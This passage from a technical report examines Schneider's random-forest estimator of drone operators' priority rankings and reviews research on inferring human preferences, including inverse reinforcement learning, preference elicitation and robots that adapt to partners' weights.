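Schneider treats the estimation as a *label ranking* problem, in which a program receives a description of a case and puts a fixed set of labels in order. Here the case is a moment in the mission and the labels are the nine quality goals.

The control station logged more than 115,000 events during 10.3 hours of flying. Schneider's software turned these into a snapshot every four seconds, about 9,000 in total. Each snapshot had 113 inputs, including the state of the aircraft and its sensor, the weather, and what the operator was doing with the interface. The software expressed positions as distances and bearings from the aircraft or from the point its sensor was aimed at, because operators think about places that way. It also summarised how many other aircraft, ground targets and airspace restrictions were nearby, and on which side.

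Most snapshots fell between pauses and had no ranking of their own, so Schneider gave each one the ranking from the pause that best matched its situation. He assumed that an operator's priorities stay the same until something disturbs the situation. Because the 9,000 snapshots share only 131 rankings, they provide much less evidence than they seem to.

The program that learns from the snapshots is a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that each ask a series of yes-or-no questions. Schneider adapted it from a 2018 design by Zhou and Qiu. It builds each tree in four steps:

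1. It gives the tree a random sample of the snapshots.
2. It looks at a random selection of the inputs and picks the question that best separates snapshots with different top-ranked goals.
3. It repeats this on each side of the split, stopping when all the snapshots in a group have the same top-ranked goal or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
4. It combines the rankings in each final group into one.

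To choose a question, the program uses *entropy*, a measure of how mixed a group is. Suppose a group contains eight snapshots, four with custody at the top and four with manoeuvrability. Its entropy is 1, the maximum for two options. One possible question is whether an airspace restriction is within 5 kilometres. If the answer is yes for all four manoeuvrability snapshots and one custody snapshot, the "yes" group has an entropy of 0.72 and the "no" group an entropy of 0. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.45, so the question reduces the entropy by 0.55. A question that left both groups evenly mixed would not reduce the entropy.

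The program combines rankings by a *Borda count*, which in its simplest form averages each goal's rank. Suppose one snapshot has the order custody, time on station, manoeuvrability, and another has manoeuvrability, custody, time on station. The average ranks are 1.5 for custody, 2 for manoeuvrability and 2.5 for time on station. The combined order is therefore custody, manoeuvrability, time on station, an order that neither snapshot had. This is useful because nine goals have 362,880 possible orders, and the operators had supplied only 131 examples.

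For a new snapshot, each tree produces a ranking, and the forest combines these rankings in the same way. The final version had 25 trees, probably with seven levels of questions each. Schneider's text gives nine levels, but he also argues that nine would fit the training data too closely. This version could estimate the rankings for a whole mission in a few seconds, which is fast enough to use in flight.

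### Static and dynamic tests

Schneider trained the forest on 16 of the 21 missions flown and tested it on the other five. Because he put each mission entirely in one set, nearly identical snapshots from the same flight could not end up in both. But both sets included all three scripts, so the forest had already learned from other operators who flew the same events, and its performance on a mission with an unfamiliar script is unknown.

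The static test compared the forest's ranking with one the operator had just given, using the two snapshots closest to each pause, 56 in all. The median divergence was between 0.40 and 0.45, depending on the version of the forest. This is clearly better than the 0.67 expected from guessing, but about as bad as swapping the operator's first and last goals.

The dynamic test used all 2,353 snapshots from the five missions to show how the estimates behaved over time. The median divergence was 0.5, or 0.4 without one operator whose rankings had also differed most from everyone else's in that mission. The divergence stayed the same from one snapshot to the next more than 80% of the time. Stability matters to an operator who doesn't want to keep correcting the software, but it is useful only if the estimate changes when the operator's priorities change.

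When the control link dropped out in the third mission, the estimate got worse because the snapshots didn't include the state of the link. The forest also missed the change in priorities when the generator failed in the second mission, even though its inputs fully recorded the failure. At other times, the estimate gradually improved. In one situation, divergence fell from 0.45 to 0.2 over five minutes.

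### The margin over the situation baseline

Schneider's main claim is that the forest beats what he calls the *situation baseline*. For each situation, he calculated the divergence between every pair of operators and found the range containing the middle half of the results. If the forest's ranking were only as close to the operator's as a random colleague's, a quarter of its estimates should be closer than this range, half within it and a quarter further away. The best version of the forest did better:

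| Position of the estimate | Random colleague | Best version of the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Closer than the range | 25% | 40.8% |
| Within the range | 50% | 42.8% |
| Further than the range | 25% | 16.4% |

Schneider and colleagues repeat the claim in their article on the estimator. The forest does outperform a random colleague on these figures, but a random colleague is a weak baseline. Suppose a pilot ranks four goals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. One colleague swaps the first two, another swaps the middle two and a third swaps the last two. Each colleague's ranking has a divergence of 0.25 from the pilot's, but averaging the three rankings gives the pilot's exact order. The forest also averages rankings from several operators, so some of its advantage may come from averaging rather than from information about the situation.

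A fairer baseline would be the average ranking of the other operators in the same situation. An even simpler one would be a single fixed ranking for every mission, which might do quite well because operators nearly always ranked custody high and time on station low. Schneider reports neither comparison.

He did compare five versions of the forest with different inputs. The score in this table combines two measures of how the estimates compare with the situation baseline, and lower is better:

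| Inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Situation only | 0.574 |
| Situation and the operator's top-ranked goal | 0.552 |
| Situation and fuel | 0.530 |
| Situation, fuel and the top-ranked goal | 0.526 |
| Situation, fuel, the top-ranked goal and the operator's identity | 0.418 |

Fuel helped because every mission started with full tanks and used fuel at a steady rate, so the fuel level showed how much time had passed. The missions were scripted, so elapsed time was a good guide to which event was happening. This reason would not apply on a real flight.

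The top-ranked goal represents a small amount of explicit communication, as if the operator had pressed a button to indicate what mattered most. Adding it as an input barely improved the forest's score, even though it was one-ninth of the answer. The goal was just another input, and nothing forced the forest to rank it first in its estimate.

Knowing who the operator was made the largest difference. This would be expected if people have lasting priorities that carry over from one mission to another, but it could also happen if each operator habitually put the irrelevant goals in the same order. The five versions did not differ significantly in the static test, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

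The forest did worst with operators who had unusual rankings. Schneider reasonably points out that these operators were different rather than wrong. But an estimate would be most valuable for them, because a designer could already guess a typical operator's priorities.

### Rankings as the true answer

All these results treat the ranking an operator gave at a pause as the operator's true priorities. Asking the operator makes sense because no one else has direct access to those priorities. Asking during a mission also avoids relying on memory, which the ratings Bruni and colleagues collected after each mission depended on.

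But the rankings, like those ratings, depend on people knowing what they are trading off. The researchers also chose the nine goals and their wording, and operators had to rank one above another even if they cared about both equally. Seeing manoeuvrability on the list may also make an operator think about it more once the mission resumes.

Schneider used the control station's log only to predict the operators' rankings. He reports no test of whether the rankings predicted what the operators did, although the logged speeds would have allowed one. An operator who ranks time on station first, for example, should fly at a more economical speed than one who ranks manoeuvrability first. If rankings and behaviour disagreed, it would be unclear which an agent should follow.

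The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Seven men from one squadron can't represent operators in general, and two unusual missions among the five in the test set noticeably changed the results. Schneider calls the work exploratory and recommends a larger study with a revised list of goals and more training in using the list.

The simulator had only two agents, an autopilot and a warning system, and neither used the estimates. The quality goals were partly meant for agents that Schneider imagined on a future aircraft, such as an automatic route planner and a sensor manager. Operators therefore ranked instructions for software that didn't exist, and never saw an aircraft respond to their answers. The study also left out the constraints, so nobody has shown that operators would override them at the right moments.

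Schneider leaves to future work the decisive experiment, which would compare teams working with and without the estimates. The result would depend on how the agents used the rankings. If a route planner made only small adjustments, an estimate 0.4 away from the operator's ranking might do little harm. A planner that rebuilt the whole route around the top-ranked goal could send the aircraft home early to save fuel while the operator was trying to keep a target in view.

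## Why a recognised task leaves priorities open

Of the seven main systems, only Schneider's software estimates how a person weighs one quality of the work against another. In the other six, any preferences come from the designers.

| System | What the software observes | Candidate explanations | Where preferences enter | Whether the person can correct the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPAL, in the Pilot's Associate | Cockpit controls and aircraft readings | Plans and goals in a plan-goal graph | Constraints that experts write | Not directly |
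| ACTIN, in OFMspert | Commands, requests for displays, equipment events | Jobs, plans and goals in the operator function model | The control centre's procedures | No, though the operator can decline Ally's help |
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate (Miller) | Crew actions and sensor data | Tasks in the mission's network | Designers' scores for screen layouts | Yes, the task, with four buttons |
| Nevada robot (Kelley and colleagues) | Trends in distance and angle | Five activities | Nowhere | No |
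| Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method | Some of the person's actions | A list of goals | Action costs that the designer supplies | No |
| Socratic | Every move on the map | Each player's next destination | One reward for the whole team | No, though players can ignore the advice |
| Operationalized Intent (Schneider) | Aircraft, weather and use of the controls | Orders of nine quality goals | The estimate itself | Yes in the design, but untested |

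The planner-based method looks the easiest to extend because it represents preferences as numbers, which a designer can change without altering the rest of the method. The designer still has to find out which numbers describe a particular person.

### One task, two routes

Suppose a helicopter pilot has to take supplies to an outpost. Route A takes 10 minutes, 2 of them within range of enemy radar. Route B takes 6 minutes, 5 of them within range. Let *w* be the weight the pilot puts on time, from 0 to 1, and 1 − *w* the weight on exposure to the radar:

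cost = *w* × time + (1 − *w*) × exposure

The weighted sum is then 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w* for route A and 6*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + *w* for route B. The pilot prefers A when 2 + 8*w* is less than 5 + *w*, which is true when *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

Both routes lead to the outpost. A recogniser could be certain of the goal on either route and still have no value for *w*.

If the pilot takes A, *w* is between 0 and 0.43. The pilot has accepted 4 more minutes of flying to avoid 3 minutes of exposure, so a minute of exposure must be at least as bad as 1.33 minutes of flying, but it could be as bad as 2 minutes of flying or 20.

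This bound may not be enough to predict the pilot's next choice. Suppose the radar moves, and the choice is now between B and a longer route, D, which takes 16 minutes, 2 of them in radar range. D is better if *w* is below 3/13, or about 0.23, so a pilot who took A on the first day could prefer either route on the second. If the pilot takes B, that choice narrows *w* to between 0.23 and 0.43.

Other choices reveal nothing about *w*. If the only alternative to A had been a route of 12 minutes with 4 in range, A would have been better on both counts, and a pilot with any value of *w* would have taken it. A long record of competent work may therefore contain few informative choices. A choice is also evidence about *w* only if the pilot knew about both routes and was free to choose between them.

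### Adding rankings to the list of candidates

A recogniser could treat each pair of a task and a ranking, such as "supply the outpost, with safety before speed", as a separate candidate and apply Bayes' rule as usual. However, Schneider's nine quality goals have 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 possible orders, so five candidate tasks would give 1,814,400 pairs.

Ramírez and Geffner's method needs two plans for each candidate. The optimal planner took at least 30 seconds per plan on their word problems, and at that speed, scoring every candidate ranking for a single task would take about 252 days. Faster software might score all the rankings in seconds, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

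Evidence about priorities is harder to get. An observer who sees the teammate take A instead of B learns only how they rank speed against exposure, which leaves 181,440 rankings that fit equally well. If every choice halved the list like this, the observer would need 19 choices to identify one ranking. The operators in Schneider's study changed their rankings during every mission, so early choices would be out of date before the observer had collected enough.

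A ranking also doesn't predict which route the pilot will take. Suppose *w* is 0.46. This pilot puts more weight on exposure than on time and would rank safety first, yet prefers the faster and more exposed route B, because 0.46 is above 3/7. To predict the route from the ranking alone, the recogniser would have to assume that no saving in time could make up for even a slight increase in exposure, and few people choose that way.

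Coarser rankings shorten the list. There are 504 ways to pick and order the top three of nine goals, and only 84 if their order doesn't matter. Another option is a three-level scale, which *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) used with a software partner in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver dishes together. The scale offered "discourage", "neutral" and "encourage" for each of three behaviours: putting onions in the pot, plating a dish and delivering it. That gives 27 settings, few enough for people to choose one themselves. The same scale for nine quality goals would have 19,683 settings, and it still wouldn't show how much time a person would give up for safety.

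Numerical weights do show that. Nine weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1 have 43,758 combinations, far fewer than the rankings, although steps this large can't give nine goals nine different weights. Software also doesn't have to test each combination separately. If a weight of 0.30 explains a pilot's choices well, 0.31 probably will too, so an algorithm can search in the direction that improves the fit.

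### Inferring the weights from behaviour

Reward inference is the main method for inferring a teammate's priorities. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover the reward from the behaviour.

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example of a task in which it is hard to write down how to trade off the aims. They assume that an expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, just as the pilot minimises a weighted sum of time and exposure, and they learn from demonstrations. Arora and Doshi (2021) suggest using recorded car journeys to learn how drivers weigh safety against speed when joining a motorway. The result would describe a typical driver, which is useful for predicting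 traffic but less useful for helping one person.

Ramachandran and Amir keep a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of picking one. Suppose the pilot's *w* is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the pilot usually but not always takes the route that is better under *w*. With β = 1 in the logistic formula from planner-based recognition, the probability of taking A is 0.91, 0.38 or 0.04 respectively. Once the pilot has taken A, Bayes' rule gives the three weights probabilities of 0.69, 0.29 and 0.03. The software can then act cautiously if a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

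A weighted sum may be too simple a model of people's priorities. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) fitted models to people's choices about dividing work between a person and an AI system. People gave more weight to a person's experience when the work was unpleasant than when it was enjoyable. A model with a single weight for enjoyment would average the two weights and underestimate how much people would sacrifice to avoid unpleasant work.

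Even when a weighted sum is the right model, many sets of weights can explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because every action is equally good. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. For the pilot who took A over B, this rule would select *w* = 0. The software would then expect the pilot to fly any distance to avoid one more minute of exposure, which goes far beyond the evidence.

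### Preferences or mistakes

Inferring a reward gets harder if the person may be making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" for whatever turns a person's preferences into behaviour, including their biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any preferences can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

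A pilot who always flies sheltered routes may dislike exposure and plan well. The pilot could instead have no preferences and fly these routes out of habit, or could love exposure but plan so badly that they always pick the route they would enjoy least. All three explanations predict the same flights in every situation, so watching more flights would never show which one is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two explanations, though most people would dismiss them as far-fetched. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the pilot's behaviour, and "has no preferences and behaves like this" adds almost nothing to a description of that behaviour. A realistic account of the pilot's aims and biases is longer. Reversing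 both the aims and the planning in that account barely changes its length, so the perverse pilot is about as simple as the sensible one. The measure depends on the programming language, and their argument covers only "reasonable" languages, which nobody has managed to define precisely.

A machine that acts on the wrong explanation could make a serious mistake. If it assumes nothing about the person's rationality, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

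Armstrong and Mindermann accept that reward inference works well on many well-specified problems, but they conclude that it needs "normative assumptions", which observation cannot supply. In a cockpit, designers can safely make some of these assumptions, such as that pilots prefer not to be shot at. It is harder to decide how often a pilot fails to take the route they would prefer.

Suppose the pilot repeats the choice between A and B many times and takes A on 80% of flights. The logistic formula gives the probability of taking A as 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3 − 7*w*))), where a higher β means a more consistent pilot. Several combinations of β and *w* produce exactly 80%:

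| Consistency, β | Weight on time, *w* | Predicted share of flights on B when the alternative is D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 22% |

From the first pair of routes alone, the observer cannot tell a consistent pilot who gives time a fair amount of weight from an erratic one who gives it almost none. The second pair distinguishes these two, but it could not identify the perverse pilot, because reversing the signs of β and both weights leaves every prediction unchanged.

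### Varied situations, assumptions and questions

Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), study what an observer can learn from a series of different tasks. They divide a person's reward into a part that belongs to the task and a part that the person brings to every task, which is close to the distinction between goals and priorities. In their driving example, the task part might reward completing a parking manoeuvre and the personal part might reward courtesy to pedestrians.

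Watching a single task can't identify a teammate's priorities, but if the observer can choose the tasks, each one can halve the range of possible values. For example, if *w*, the weight a pilot gives to time relative to exposure, lies between 0.23 and 0.43, a good next test would be to offer a route that takes 6 extra minutes to avoid 3 minutes of exposure. The pilot would value the two options equally at *w* = 0.33, the middle of that range. Starting from the full range of 0 to 1, seven such tests would narrow *w* to a range less than 0.01 wide.

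A machine teammate can't send a pilot on contrived flights, but Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the observer does not choose. Their algorithm proposes a course of action for each task. If the proposal falls short of the best one by more than a set tolerance, the person demonstrates what to do, and the algorithm rules out the weights that conflict with the demonstration. With nine weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, their proof limits the number of demonstrations to about 860, though ordinary work might need far fewer. If the tasks are all alike, the algorithm learns little about the weights, but it can still do the tasks by repeating what the person did.

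The guarantee also assumes that people demonstrate the best action for their own preferences, and that those preferences stay the same from one task to the next. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch relax the first assumption in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They show that observing sufficiently different environments can identify the reward even when people's choices vary randomly, as long as the variation takes a particular form.

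Human mistakes are often systematic. Suppose the pilot wrongly believes that the radar is switched off and takes route B every day. Software that allows only for occasional slips would count each flight as further evidence that the pilot cares little about exposure. Armstrong and Mindermann review programs that estimate preferences together with specific biases, such as a tendency to plan only a short way ahead. The designers of these programs first had to decide what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and take this to mean that people share the kind of assumptions a machine would need.

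Asking the pilot "Would you fly 6 extra minutes to avoid 3 minutes in radar range?" gives the same information as the contrived flight. It also assumes that people know what they want and say so. Nine quality goals involve eight independent trade-offs, so asking seven questions about each would mean 56 questions, too many to ask during a mission.

Several recent experiments have tested such questions with people. In *CRED* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between two possible paths for a robot, and software inferred weights from their choices. The researchers wrote the instructions to match a known set of weights, such as −1 for distance, −2 for grass and −5 for asphalt, so they could measure the error. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also assigned the priorities, telling participants that a robot carrying coffee should keep the mug upright, stay near the table and avoid a laptop and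 a person. After three demonstrations, participants answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The study tested whether the robot learned better if it used prior knowledge to choose its questions and explained why it was asking.

Assigned priorities make the error measurable, but they also make the questions easier to answer, because participants know what they are supposed to want. Without assigned priorities, a pilot may not have decided how much delay is acceptable until asked.

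The choice of measure also matters. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), in which 101 people taught a robot, uses *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the learned preferences instead of the true ones. If the pilot's *w* is really 0.6 and the software estimates 0.3, it will choose route A at a cost of 6.8 when B would have cost 5.6, so the regret is 1.2. If *w* is really 0.4 and the estimate is 0.1, the error is just as large, but both values favour A, so the regret is zero. *CRED* instead reports the correlation between the inferred and true rewards, which doesn't directly show whether an error would change what the robot does.

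People may also answer a different question from the intended one. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of short animations of a robot. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the animation with the lower score, even though the scores were on the screen, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. They may have been judging appearance instead of results, or the score may have left out something they cared about. Their answers alone don't show which, so it is again hard to separate preferences from mistakes.

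A robot can also identify gaps in what it has learned. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants taught a robot by guiding its arm by hand. Some saw only the movement it planned to make, while others also heard a statement of those gaps. Participants generally found the workload low, which the paper suggests may be because they were under no time pressure. Helicopter crews usually work under time pressure, so they might find the workload higher.

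Language models let people state priorities in ordinary words. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) asked participants to look at pictures of situations and describe how a robot should move, including its speed, its distance from people and the length of its route. Two language models turned the descriptions into rules, which the robot's software could convert into numerical preferences. Participants rated the output of both models positively overall, but without seeing a robot act on it.

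### Partners with rewards of their own

Most software partners, including Socratic, are built on the assumption that everyone on the team wants the same thing. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. In their experiments, the software TALP works with partners that each have a personal reward it cannot observe.

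TALP has a fixed list of possible rewards, which Wu and colleagues call intentions. For each intention, they trained a varied group of simulated partners and merged them into a single model that gives the probability of every action. That probability is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The prior comes from a language model, which compares what the partner says, such as "go to the bottom-left", with a description of each intention.

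At first, TALP acts in a way that suits partners with any intention. It calculates the entropy of its probabilities after each step, and once this falls below a set level it commits to the most probable intention and switches to behaviour trained for it. The tests used a grid world and Overcooked, with three other methods for comparison:

| What the partner says | TALP, grid world | Best other method, grid world | TALP, Overcooked | Best other method, Overcooked |
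|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.535 | 0.459 | 43.9 | 39.1 |
| Vague description | 0.552 | 0.352 | 45.4 | 39.3 |
| Precise description | 0.573 | 0.376 | 49.2 | 38.4 |

The scores are average rewards. TALP scored highest even without language, and language raised its scores further. In the grid world, language lowered the other methods' scores, so some of TALP's lead there comes from their poor use of language. Wu and colleagues do not separately report how often TALP identified the right intention, and all the partners were simulated.

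A personal reward could in principle express a priority such as caution, but an intention like "go to the bottom-left" is a goal in this report's terms. A fixed list of intentions would again become too long if it had to cover rankings of priorities. TALP also commits to one intention, whereas a partner's priorities can change halfway through a task.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) had already trained software with simulated partners that follow hidden rewards, although Wu and colleagues call the problem of partners with unobserved personal rewards unexplored. The 2023 paper shows that a suitable hidden reward can reproduce any consistent behaviour by a partner who does not adapt. This makes hidden rewards useful for generating varied training partners, but the same flexibility troubles Armstrong and Mindermann, because a reward that can explain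 anything reveals little about what the partner wants. The trained software still maximises the reward for the task, so with a cautious partner it would learn to work around the caution rather than respect it.

*CooT* (2025) compared this method with three others in a test with human partners. Thirty-six people each played 32 rounds of Overcooked, eight in a row with each of four software partners. Eighteen chose CooT, which adapts to a partner over successive rounds, as their favourite. This is a clear result, since four equally good partners would have got about nine votes each. Participants often commented that CooT's coordination improved as they played. The test showed that people notice and like adaptation, but CooT adapted to how they played and did not separately estimate what they cared about.

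Two other studies hid a goal from the software. *AssistanceZero* (2025) had 16 people build a structure in the game Minecraft that they could see and their assistant could not. Each person built it alone, with an expert human and with each of two software assistants, in random order. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), 279 people walked to a workstation while software inferred which one they were heading for and fetched the right tool. Showing some of them the software's current guess improved their impression of the collaboration but not the team's performance, which fits the finding that the helicopter pilots liked the buttons that displayed their inferred tasks.

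For tests in which a machine estimated a human partner's own weights, the best evidence is slightly older. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a person and a robot searched a series of sites for threats, and the robot used Bayesian reward inference to estimate the person's weights. The experiments compared three strategies:

- The robot assumed that the person's weights were the same as its own.
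- The robot learned the person's weights to predict their trust and behaviour, but kept acting on its own.
- The robot learned the person's weights and adopted them.

Adopting the individual's weights brought no apparent benefit when the robot started with a good estimate of what people generally value. Without that estimate, adopting them led to high trust, and participants thought that performance was better, although objective performance stayed the same. A reasonable guess about people in general may therefore be enough when people in a group are alike. The risk of the task may also matter, because in simulations for *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), sharing the person's values was important for trust when the overall risk was high.

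Adapting may have been useful even though performance didn't change. Whether a team that finishes sooner but takes more risks has done better depends on the weights given to time and risk. A related paper, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), says that the human and the robot each have their own reward function and that neither is the true one. Researchers could score each team by its human member's weights, but they would first need a reliable way to find out those weights.
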